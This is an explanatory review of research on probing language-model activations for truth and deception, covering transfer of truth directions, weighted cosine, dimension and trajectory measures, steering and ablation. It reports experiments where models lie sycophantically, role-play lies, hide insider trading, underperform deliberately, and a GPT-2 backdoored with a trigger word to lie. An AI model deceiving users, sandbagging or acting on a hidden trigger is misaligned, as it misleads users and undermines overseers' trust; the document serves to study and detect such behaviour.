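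A probe trained on any one type of statement worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This is strong evidence that the types share something, because knowing how many sides a triangle has seems to have little in common with knowing the plot of *Peter Pan*. The probes also worked on some earlier tests in which models hid insider trading, deliberately underperformed or lied while playing a role.

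Two further datasets gave very different results. For the sycophantic lying dataset, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and math questions. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option. If the model switched to the user's option, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user preferred the option the model had originally chosen. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

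In the other dataset, called expectation-inverted, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, true statements count as lies and false ones as honest.

Probes trained on the five types had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these two datasets. The labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, so a probe that detected only truth should have scored close to 0 on it, while one that detected whether a statement was what the user expected should have scored close to 1. The probes' scores were not close to either value. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types, so its ranking of those statements was partly reversed.

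Another possible explanation for the failure on sycophancy is that the model sometimes changed its mind, in which case its new answer was not a lie. The invented experts included a physics professor and a research scientist, and the model was more likely to defer to them when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues got much the same results when they kept only cases where the model had been confident or had originally been right, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

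They then trained a single probe on all these types of data. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset, including on the two on which the other probes had failed. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes had missed it.

Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a chatbot, seems to have moved the sycophantic answers away from the other statements. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chatbots are more sycophantic than base models, but it could equally be a by-product of whatever made chatbots more sycophantic. In the Qwen models, the directions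 moved apart only when the researchers limited the size of the probes' weights more strongly.

### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

Ying and colleagues found that the usual cosine was a poor guide to transfer in their own data. Most cosines were near zero, even for pairs such as definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was almost perfect. They replaced it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

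weighted cosine = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) √(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which lists how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If the data vary equally in every direction, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

If w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10), their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. If the first entry of the activations has variance 100 and the second has variance 0.01, the numerator of the weighted cosine is 100×1×1 + 0.01×10×(−10) = 99. Each square root in the denominator is √(100 + 0.01×100) = √101, so the weighted cosine is 99/101 = +0.98.

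Four invented activations with exactly these variances show why the weighted figure is the useful one.

| Activation | Label | Score from w_A | Score from w_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | true | 11 | 9 |
| (10, −0.1) | true | 9 | 11 |
| (−10, 0.1) | false | −9 | −11 |
| (−10, −0.1) | false | −11 | −9 |

Both probes classify all four correctly. They weight the second entry completely differently, but that entry varies too little to affect the classifications. Real activations also vary little along many directions. Ying and colleagues' data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions, which leaves thousands of directions where two probes can have unrelated weights with almost no effect on their scores.

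Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. On several kinds of simulated data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% and the ordinary one between 1% and 55%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) adds a theory of why the weighted cosine tracks transfer, and reports the same relationship in eight combinations of models, layers and concepts. The theory assumes that probe scores are roughly normally distributed, but the relationship also held on data built to violate that assumption.

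The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is 0.98 for the two columns of scores in the table. The result is therefore less surprising than it seems, because any probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe trained on the test subject will also do well. The measure explains why transfer succeeded or failed, but it can't predict transfer to a subject without labels, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that subject.

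Low ordinary cosines between probes, such as those reported by Azizian and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues, don't by themselves establish separate truth directions, because such probes can still give nearly the same scores. But many of Azizian and colleagues' probes also failed on new tasks.

### A shared direction that neither probe finds

A probe's failure to transfer from one type of statement to another doesn't rule out a shared truth direction either. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, true and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. When t_G and t_P are equally long, these two directions are at right angles, so a probe trained on affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones, although t_G separates true from false in both. For example, if t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), the two directions are (1, 1) and (1,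 −1).

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found a more extreme example in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than those Bao and colleagues tested. A direction calculated only from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction calculated from both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. By the test Bao and colleagues used, this model would have no consistent truth direction.

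Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions in the same model by erasing directions one at a time. They trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on insider trading, and later ones also worked on every dataset. After removing several directions shared by all datasets or by groups of them, they trained new probes on single datasets. Most of these probes still did well on their own dataset but were close to chance on the others. This is consistent with the topic-specific features Bürger and colleagues found in their smaller collection.

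A different erasure method gave evidence of directions shared by some types of truth but not others. It removes all linear information about one type of truth while changing the activations as little as possible. After Ying and colleagues erased one of the five types, probes for the other types still worked on their own data. Some continued to transfer to certain types but failed completely on others. In a model fitted to the whole pattern, directions shared by three to six datasets accounted for most of it. The fitting procedure favored explanations with few groups of directions, so this breakdown is only one possibility.

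The differences between subjects are at least partly real. Vicidomini measured truth axes for different categories of fact in 14 small models and compared how the axes were arranged relative to one another. The arrangements were similar for every pair of models, which would be unlikely if the axes differed only because of estimation errors.

### What joint training can show

Successful joint training doesn't prove that a shared direction exists, just as failed transfer doesn't disprove it. In the example with t_G and t_P, the affirmative and negated differences, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. Measured along axes that follow them, they become (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4). In this description, one feature separates true affirmative statements from false ones, an unrelated feature does the same for negated statements, and no feature represents truth in general. Yet a probe that adds the two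 features together classifies both kinds of statement correctly, and its direction is exactly t_G.

The same thing can happen with more subjects. For each subject i, let dᵢ be the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. A direction w that separates the averages of every subject by the same amount has to satisfy

w·dᵢ = 1 for every i

This gives one equation per subject and one unknown per activation entry. As long as no dᵢ is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists, whatever the subjects have in common. Ying and colleagues had about ten datasets and 8,192 unknowns. Statements vary around their averages, so a solution won't always classify individual statements well. But joint training can succeed without a shared concept, and separate features would also produce poor transfer followed by good joint training.

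The expectation-inverted dataset makes this a practical concern. True statements belong on the honest side in the five ordinary types, but on the lying side under the pretend-to-be-dishonest prompt. The joint probe classifies both correctly, so its score can't be a measure of truth. It could be tracking whether the listener would be misled, which would fit all the labels, but so would a combination of unrelated features. A useful control would be to reverse the labels of whole datasets at random and retrain. If joint training still succeeded, its success with the original labels would be weak evidence of what the model represents.

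Testing on a kind of data left out of training is more informative, because a general direction should extend to it and a sum of separate features shouldn't. The results depend on what researchers leave out:

- For new topics, training on both affirmative and negated statements was enough for Bürger and colleagues.
- For new types of truth, Ying and colleagues needed only one of the five types to do well on the rest.
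- For sycophancy, probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than chance in chat models.
- For the model's own mistakes, training on six tasks was not enough for Azizian and colleagues to predict errors on a seventh.

Training probes on more varied data may help them generalize. Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized well to new tasks. Their own combined probe also did well on the three earlier deception tests, which its training data seem not to have included, but so did some probes trained on a single type of truth. A harder test would be to train a probe on the five types and the expectation-inverted set together, then test it on sycophantic answers. If the probe found a direction that represents misleading the listener, it should classify those answers correctly.

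The evidence therefore favors a direction shared by many kinds of plain statement, along with others specific to particular subjects. The evidence is much weaker for a single direction that also covers sycophancy and a model's own errors. Whether the model uses the shared direction is a separate question. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiment, most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one weakened it.

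A stricter threshold can reduce the share of wrong answers a probe accepts on an unfamiliar subject, but the probe then rejects more correct answers too. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task left out of training. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most conservative method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

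## Do other geometric properties say more than a direction?

A probe may fail on a new subject because a single direction is too simple to describe how a model represents truth. Some researchers therefore measure other geometric properties, such as how many directions matter, how many dimensions a set of activations occupies, or how an activation changes from layer to layer. These measures can capture patterns that a single direction misses, but they can also fit more noise, so researchers should check whether they beat a well-tuned linear probe on the same data.

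In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) ran this test for hallucinations, fluent answers that are false or unsupported. They fed ready-made factual and hallucinated responses from three datasets to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights had an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat it. The difference of means alone reached 0.834. Correcting it for how the activations scatter, much as Marks and Tegmark did, raised this to 0.920.

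When Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. Logistic regression would produce this drop even if something else carried the signal, because its best-fitting weights are all zero once the two classes have the same average. The failure of the twelve alternatives is better evidence that nothing else does, but it covers only text supplied to the models. Lee and colleagues cite other work in which small neural networks beat linear probes on text that models wrote freely.

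A single truth axis seems to miss more in some conditions than in others. Vicidomini found that a full linear probe's advantage over a single axis grows with the share of facts a small model can't produce. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that in step-by-step reasoning, the truth signal is mixed with the kind of step, such as planning or recalling a fact, so one probe for all steps performs worse than separate probes for each kind.

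*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) distinguishes between the number of dimensions the activations fill, whatever they represent, and the number needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Several directions at once

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that each control whether a model calls a statement true. A concept cone is the set of all directions

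v = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ

where v₁ to vₖ are at right angles to one another, no λ is negative, and at least one is positive. If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains these two directions and everything between them.

Yu and colleagues fitted the vectors so that adding v should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, ablating v should make it answer "No" to a true one, and neither should change its replies to unrelated instructions much. They then drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often ablation switched a truthful answer to an untruthful one.

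| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

No cone did better than the single direction, which left almost no room for improvement. The larger models have other directions that can switch the answer, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether a cone detects falsehoods better than a linear probe. Their fitting procedure also rewards any direction that makes "Yes" more likely, so the extra directions might represent agreement with the user. Asking "Is it false that Paris is in France?" would help distinguish agreement from truth.

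Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference of means. In Gemma-2-9B, only v₁ overlapped with it (cosines of 0.12 to 0.23), while the cosines for the other vectors were a few billionths. They take this as a sign of additional structure. But even random directions are rarely this close to perpendicular, so the tiny values probably come from the fitting procedure.

### How many dimensions the activations fill

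A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) proposed that activations have a higher intrinsic dimension when an answer is untruthful. They reasoned that a correct answer resembles human text, while an invented one mixes a human prompt with the model's own distribution.

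They estimated the dimension around each answer's last activation from the distances Q₁ to Q_T to its T nearest neighbors:

m = (T − 1) / Σ log(Q_T/Qⱼ), summed over j = 1 to T − 1

On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbors, while in a solid it multiplies the number by eight. Most neighbors in a solid are therefore near the outer edge, which makes the logarithms small and m large. These invented distances show the effect.

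| Neighbors spread | Distances to the nearest four | Sum of logs | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| along a line | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 2.37 | 1.3 |
| through a solid | 0.63, 0.79, 0.91, 1 | 0.79 | 3.8 |

Estimates from four neighbors are too high. With hundreds of neighbors spaced in the same pattern, m comes close to 1 and 3. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbors and corrected for uneven density.

Yin and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B and 0.764 for Llama-2-13B across four question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.694 and 0.736. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 0.614 and 0.618, despite training on 3,000 labeled answers per dataset. Yin and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain linear probe. Their method needs no truth labels, and it worked almost as well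 when the neighbors came from a different dataset.

Yin and colleagues tested their measure of dimension against weak labels. They counted an answer as truthful if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much wording it shares with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several hallucination detectors with GPT-4o mini judging correctness instead of ROUGE-L. The AUROC of one detector, effective rank, which also measures dimension, fell from 0.925 to 0.678 on search-engine questions answered by a Mistral model. Simple statistics about answer length did as well as some of the complex detectors. These results cast doubt on Yin and colleagues' figures but don't refute them, because effective rank is a different estimator and Yin and colleagues report that their results held under other criteria for correctness.

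The meaning of a high dimension is also unclear. Yin and colleagues found that dimension rose as they trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, and that dips in accuracy coincided with dips in dimension. But *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) compares different models and reports lower dimensions in the better-performing ones.

### The path through the layers

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a token's activation follows a path through activation space. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, first tried to tell correct answers from incorrect ones with simple summaries of this path, such as step length, curvature and total distance. None of these summaries worked consistently across models and datasets.

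They then trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, on every token's displacements hₗ₊₁ − hₗ between successive layers. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the middle layer. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over datasets not used for training.

| Training dataset | Linear probe | LSTM on displacements | LSTM on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
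| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 70.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| ARC-Easy (science exams) | 71.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 65.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% |

The LSTM on displacements beat the linear probe for all eight training datasets that Damirchi and colleagues tried, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. This is the clearest case of a trajectory method outperforming a linear probe, but the LSTM also had 4.8 million parameters and used every token at every layer. When they restricted it to the middle layer and trained it on either ARC dataset, its accuracy fell to about the probe's.

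The advantage therefore seems to come from combining layers. Displacements did better than raw activations in only one of the three comparisons. This is unsurprising, since a token's activation is the sum of its starting vector and its displacements. Lee and colleagues used a simpler way to combine layers, averaging five linear probes, and gained only 0.002 in AUROC, although on different data.

In one odd transfer result, the LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. In that test, the LSTM may be relying on something other than correctness. None of the experiments involved lying.

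Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, did apply path measurements to deception. This is a single-author preprint without independent replication. Its measure, semantic surface area, adds up the length and bending of the path:

A = Σ (Sᵢ + γκᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the length of step i, measured by how much the step changes the scores for the next token; κᵢ is the curvature at that step; and γ sets the weight given to curvature. Manson gave two small models conversations that pushed them toward five styles of reply, from honest to malicious, and collected 100 replies per style from each model. Three other language models labeled how transparent each reply was. Manson then compared the areas for only the replies on which all three agreed.

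On the prompts meant to elicit deception, Llama-3.2-3B's least transparent replies had an average area of 1,276, compared with 2,971 for medium transparency and 2,396 for high. The difference is statistically significant, but there were only five medium replies and two high ones. The smaller area of the least transparent replies also contradicts the intuition that deception takes more internal work. Gemma3-1b's 61 replies to the same prompts all received the same label, so the areas could not be compared by transparency.

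Manson emphasizes a result from Gemma3-1b on the honest prompts, where discarding disputed labels changed the p-value from 0.555 to 0.048. But 60 of the 63 remaining replies had the same label, so the test compared those 60 with the other three. It was also one of many tests. Manson argues that linear probes would probably miss this kind of deception, but did not run one.

### Comparing models through shared anchors

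A probe trained on one model can't read another's activations, because the lists of numbers may differ in length and their entries have no common meaning. Relative representations avoid this problem by describing an activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of a fixed set of prompts, called anchors:

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, aₙ))

In the invented example below, model B arranges everything as model A does, but rotated by 90°.

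| Model | a₁ | a₂ | h | r(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The descriptions match even though the activations differ. Each description has one entry per anchor, so the method also works for models whose activations have different lengths.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used 48 neutral anchor prompts to compare honest answers with role-played lies about 24 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Logistic regression trained on one model's descriptions and tested on another's had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. The mean was 0.821 when the training and test lies also came from different settings, with role-play as one and a bluffing game as the other. *Rift* too is a single-author preprint without independent replication.

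This is still a linear probe, but on new coordinates. Within Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary linear probe already separated lies from honest answers perfectly on new subjects, so the benefit of the new coordinates is transfer between models. Nyoma also rescales the descriptions separately for each model, which requires a collection of replies from the model under test.

The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with filler. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, scoring 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. When the probe trained on Qwen was tested on Phi-3, its score fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. It now rated honest answers as more likely to be lies than actual lies, which could happen if it relied on the form of the prompt. Nyoma leaves this unresolved because Phi-3's descriptions were unusually sensitive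 to the filler.

Vicidomini found that truth axes are arranged similarly across small models, which is separate evidence that models share some of their geometry. The average agreement was 0.80 after correction for measurement error, and the arrangement was absent from the vectors that enter the first layer.

### Length, vocabulary and uncertainty

Levinstein and Herrmann's objection applies to shapes as well as directions. Anything that affects activations can affect their dimension or curvature, and many of these influences may correlate with truth or deception in a particular dataset. In Qwen3-8B, for example, nouns seem to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) shows that the difference reverses when the two samples have equally varied vocabulary and equally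 common words.

Another measure in *Rift*, residual rank, shows how length can interfere. Nyoma stacks the activations of all tokens at one layer into a matrix and calculates

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The singular values σ, in descending order, measure how far the activations spread along successive directions. A high residual rank means that much of the spread lies outside the first eight directions. Nyoma trained GPT-2 small to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and trained a second copy to give only wrong answers. Residual rank was 0.165 for the first model's triggered lies, 0.076 for its honest answers and 0.077 for the second model's wrong answers. Nyoma concludes that the measure detects a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

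But only the triggered prompts contained the extra word. An eight-token text has a residual rank of zero, because a matrix with eight rows has at most eight singular values, and adding tokens tends to raise the rank. In texts this short, the trigger alone might explain much of the difference. Nyoma did control for length in a role-play experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and all 20 lies still scored higher than the matching honest answers. But the padding was one repeated word, so it matched the token count but not the variety of vocabulary.

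Lee and colleagues checked more directly by trying to detect hallucinations from response length alone. This gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, far below their linear probe's 0.952. Manson divided surface area by response length, which adjusts for length but not for topic or wording.

Uncertainty is harder to rule out because it accompanies many wrong answers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma found a residual rank of 0.208 for honest mistakes and 0.176 for correct honest answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the residual rank was higher for lies (0.279) than for mistakes (0.227), but the role-play instructions also made the prompts for lies longer. A measure of uncertainty could still help find wrong answers, but it would miss lies about things the model knows well.

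## Does the model use the direction when it answers?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones perfectly even if what it reads has no effect on the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition therefore requires that the model rely on the representation. Researchers test this by changing activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. In early experiments, changing activations along truth directions had large effects on whether models labeled statements true or false. More recent experiments on factual question answering and role-play found small effects or almost none.

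### Why a readable property may have no effect

Training a probe finds a pattern in the activations that predicts the labels. The model's later layers have their own weights, which respond to some directions and not others, so they don't necessarily use the pattern the probe found.

Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first entry then classifies every statement correctly. Suppose also that the model answers "TRUE" when its later layers compute a positive score and "FALSE" when the score is negative. For a false statement, a researcher either adds 2 to the first entry (steering) or sets it to zero (ablation). The table gives the resulting scores in three invented models.

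| Later layers compute | No change | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first entry | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| the second entry | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| the sum of both | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The model that computes the second entry does not use the first entry, which the probe reads. It still answers correctly because the second entry carries the same information. The model that computes the sum uses both entries. Ablating the first entry halves this model's score but leaves its answer at "FALSE", so a researcher who recorded only the answer would wrongly conclude that the first entry has no effect.

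Real models can carry information that they don't need for a particular answer. Layers add to the residual stream, so something an early layer computed can still be readable after the model has finished using it. The information may also serve a task other than choosing the words of the current sentence. Azaria and Mitchell expected a model to track whether a sentence was true because this helps predict the next sentence.

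Knowing a fact and judging a statement about it may also be separate processes. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic researchers found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that "Bananas are yellow" is true. If so, an intervention could change a model's verdicts on statements without changing its answers to questions. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest a similar separation between probes and outputs. Casper, who worked on the study, said in a talk that the two seem to make their predictions by different pathways, which would explain why averaging their predictions improved accuracy.

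### Copying activations between sentences

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark used it to find where LLaMA-2-13B stores information that affects its verdict on a statement. Their prompt gave two city statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabeled one for the model to judge. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and save the activation for every token at every layer.
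2. Run it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", which makes the statement false.
3. During this run, replace one activation with the saved activation for the same token and layer, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), then repeat for the next token and layer.

A large rise means that the copied activation carried something that moves the verdict toward TRUE. Three groups of activations caused a large rise. The first group, at the city's name, probably had an effect because it identified the city as Toronto. The second was at the last word of the statement and the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction. The third already contained the verdict, since converting these activations directly into words produced "true" and its variants.

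Patching shows where the relevant information is, but it copies everything that differs between the two sentences. Toronto is also more closely associated with Canada than Chicago is, so the activation at the full stop could represent that association instead of truth. One control is to copy from a sentence with a different city but the same truth value, such as "The city of Boston is in Canada." If this changes the verdict just as much, the effect has little to do with truth. A null result is also ambiguous, because later layers may get the same information from a token that the researcher didn't patch.

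### Pushing along a truth direction

Steering is more specific, because it changes activations along only one direction. Marks and Tegmark derived directions from bare statements about cities or numbers and used them to steer the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. They added a vector θ to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

Their measure compares the change with the model's normal gap between true and false statements. Let T be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over true statements and F the average over false ones. T* and F* are the same averages after steering. The normalized indirect effects are then

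false → true: (F* − F) / (T − F)

true → false: (T − T*) / (T − F)

If T = 0.6, F = −0.4 and F* = 0.3, the false-to-true effect is 0.7/1 = 0.7. A value of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The table gives results for six of the twelve directions tested.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
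|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

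A single number from this table can mislead. Suppose that the push merely damages the model, so that it can no longer tell true statements from false ones. F* and T* are then equal, and the two effects add up to exactly 1, however the total divides between them. One of them could be 0.7 without any change in what the model represents as true. In general, the sum is

1 + (F* − T*) / (T − F)

so it exceeds 1 only if steered false statements end up looking more true to the model than steered true ones. For the direction from cities and their negations, the sum is 1.82 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.76 in the 70-billion-parameter one. This is close to a complete exchange, and damage alone can't explain it.

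The direction came from bare statements about cities, which contained no Spanish vocabulary and didn't ask for a verdict. It therefore can't simply represent an upcoming "TRUE" that the model had learned to give when asked for a verdict in this format.

The direction from likely and unlikely text is harder to explain. It came from text fragments with no factual claim, and as a probe it classified true and false statements poorly across the datasets. Yet its effects add up to 1.24 in the smaller model, though only 0.95 in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it works because true Spanish statements are nearly always the more probable ones, but they list its success as an open question. Steering negated statements, where probability and truth usually conflict, would help show which of the two the model was responding to.

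### Matching the size of the push

Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means usually steered better than logistic regression, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. They conclude that it finds directions with more influence on the output. Part of its advantage could come from how they scaled θ, however. They chose the length of each vector so that, according to the probe, adding it to the average false statement gives the average true one. If δ is the average true activation minus the average false one, and w is the probe's direction, this requires

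θ = (w·δ / |w|²) w

The probe's shift, θ, is the projection of δ onto w, so it is never longer than δ and can be much shorter. If δ = (3, 2), the difference of means uses δ itself, which has length 3.6. A probe with w = (1, −1) gives θ = (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.7. The probe scores the shifted point like a true statement, although the point has moved only a short distance. Comparing the methods using shifts of equal length would show how much of the difference in their results is due to direction.

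The vector's length may also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. Adding "smaller" statements to the "larger" ones made the probe more accurate on Spanish vocabulary but made steering much weaker in the 13-billion-parameter model. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two words, so combining them largely cancels the differences between true and false and leaves a short vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separate in the same direction, and adding the "smaller" statements barely changed steering.

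A large enough push in any direction can change a model's output, so researchers should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length as the truth vector. Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, a random direction in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 entries per activation, would typically be about a hundredth as long as δ and would do nothing. Their main comparison doesn't include a random direction. The nearest substitute is the direction derived from likely and unlikely text.

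If shifting the model's activations along a truth direction changes its answers much more than shifting them equally far along random directions, the model's later layers respond to the truth direction. If the effect is no larger, the shift may have been too small, at the wrong layer, or along a direction the model doesn't use.

### From verdicts to answers

People rarely ask a chatbot to judge whether a statement is true. Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect how a model answers questions. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured log P(correct) − log P(wrong) and added the same multiple of each direction to the update computed at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

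The directions specific to one kind of data raised the measure by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small changes. If the model gave the correct answer 10 times the probability of the wrong one, the ratio would become about 10.5 with a specific direction and 9.3 with the general one.

The effects of steering depended on how strongly the model already favored the correct answer. On the tenth of questions where that preference was strongest, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. Where the model favored the wrong answer, steering had very little effect and seldom corrected the mistake. The directions that helped lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left that of the correct one unchanged.

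Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the general direction's failure. The direction may mix factual truth with whatever distinguishes sycophantic answers, and the latter matters little for these questions. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the measure even more than the general one, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the output. Such a sum could still be useful for monitoring, because a probe can read it even if the model never computes it.

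A third possibility is that the general direction only disturbs the model. Small disturbances would tend to weaken its preferences, and strong preferences can weaken the most, which fits the pattern across questions. The main results include no comparison with random directions of equal size, which would test this. This explanation is less likely for the specific directions, since random disturbances seem unlikely to improve answers in most cases, but an average gain of 0.05 still needs the same comparison.

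### Removing the direction

Steering shows whether the model can respond to a direction, while ablation is better suited to testing whether an existing behavior depends on it. In ablation, the researcher removes the direction and measures how much of a chosen behavior remains.

In the invented example about cities and countries, true statements projected to 18 on average, false ones to 5, and the lowest false one to 2. Ablation, as usually defined, sets the component along the direction to zero for every statement, which is lower than any of these values. The model might then process every statement as if it were false. A researcher can avoid this by setting the component to its average over all statements instead. Removing random directions for comparison shows how much damage to expect from any removal, and training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the information is gone.

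In the LessWrong forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) used ablation to study role-play in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. Ghosh told each model to answer as a European scholar in 1500 and asked about falsehoods that people believed at the time. The models called 41% to 89% of these falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings for these claims also moved toward "true".

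Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. It should have undone most of the effect if the persona changes what the model represents as true and the model then answers accordingly. For example, suppose a persona raises the share of these falsehoods a model affirms from 5% to 65%. Cutting that 60-point increase by 13% would still leave the model affirming about 57% of them.

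Ghosh then trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on them. Ghosh concludes that the persona affects answers mainly through some other feature at that position. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when they acquired the persona through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of parameters.

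This is the clearest example so far of a truth reading that closely tracks a model's answers but has little influence on them. The evidence comes from a forum post by a single author, Ghosh, who is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism. The tests used only linear probes.

### Two accounts of role-play

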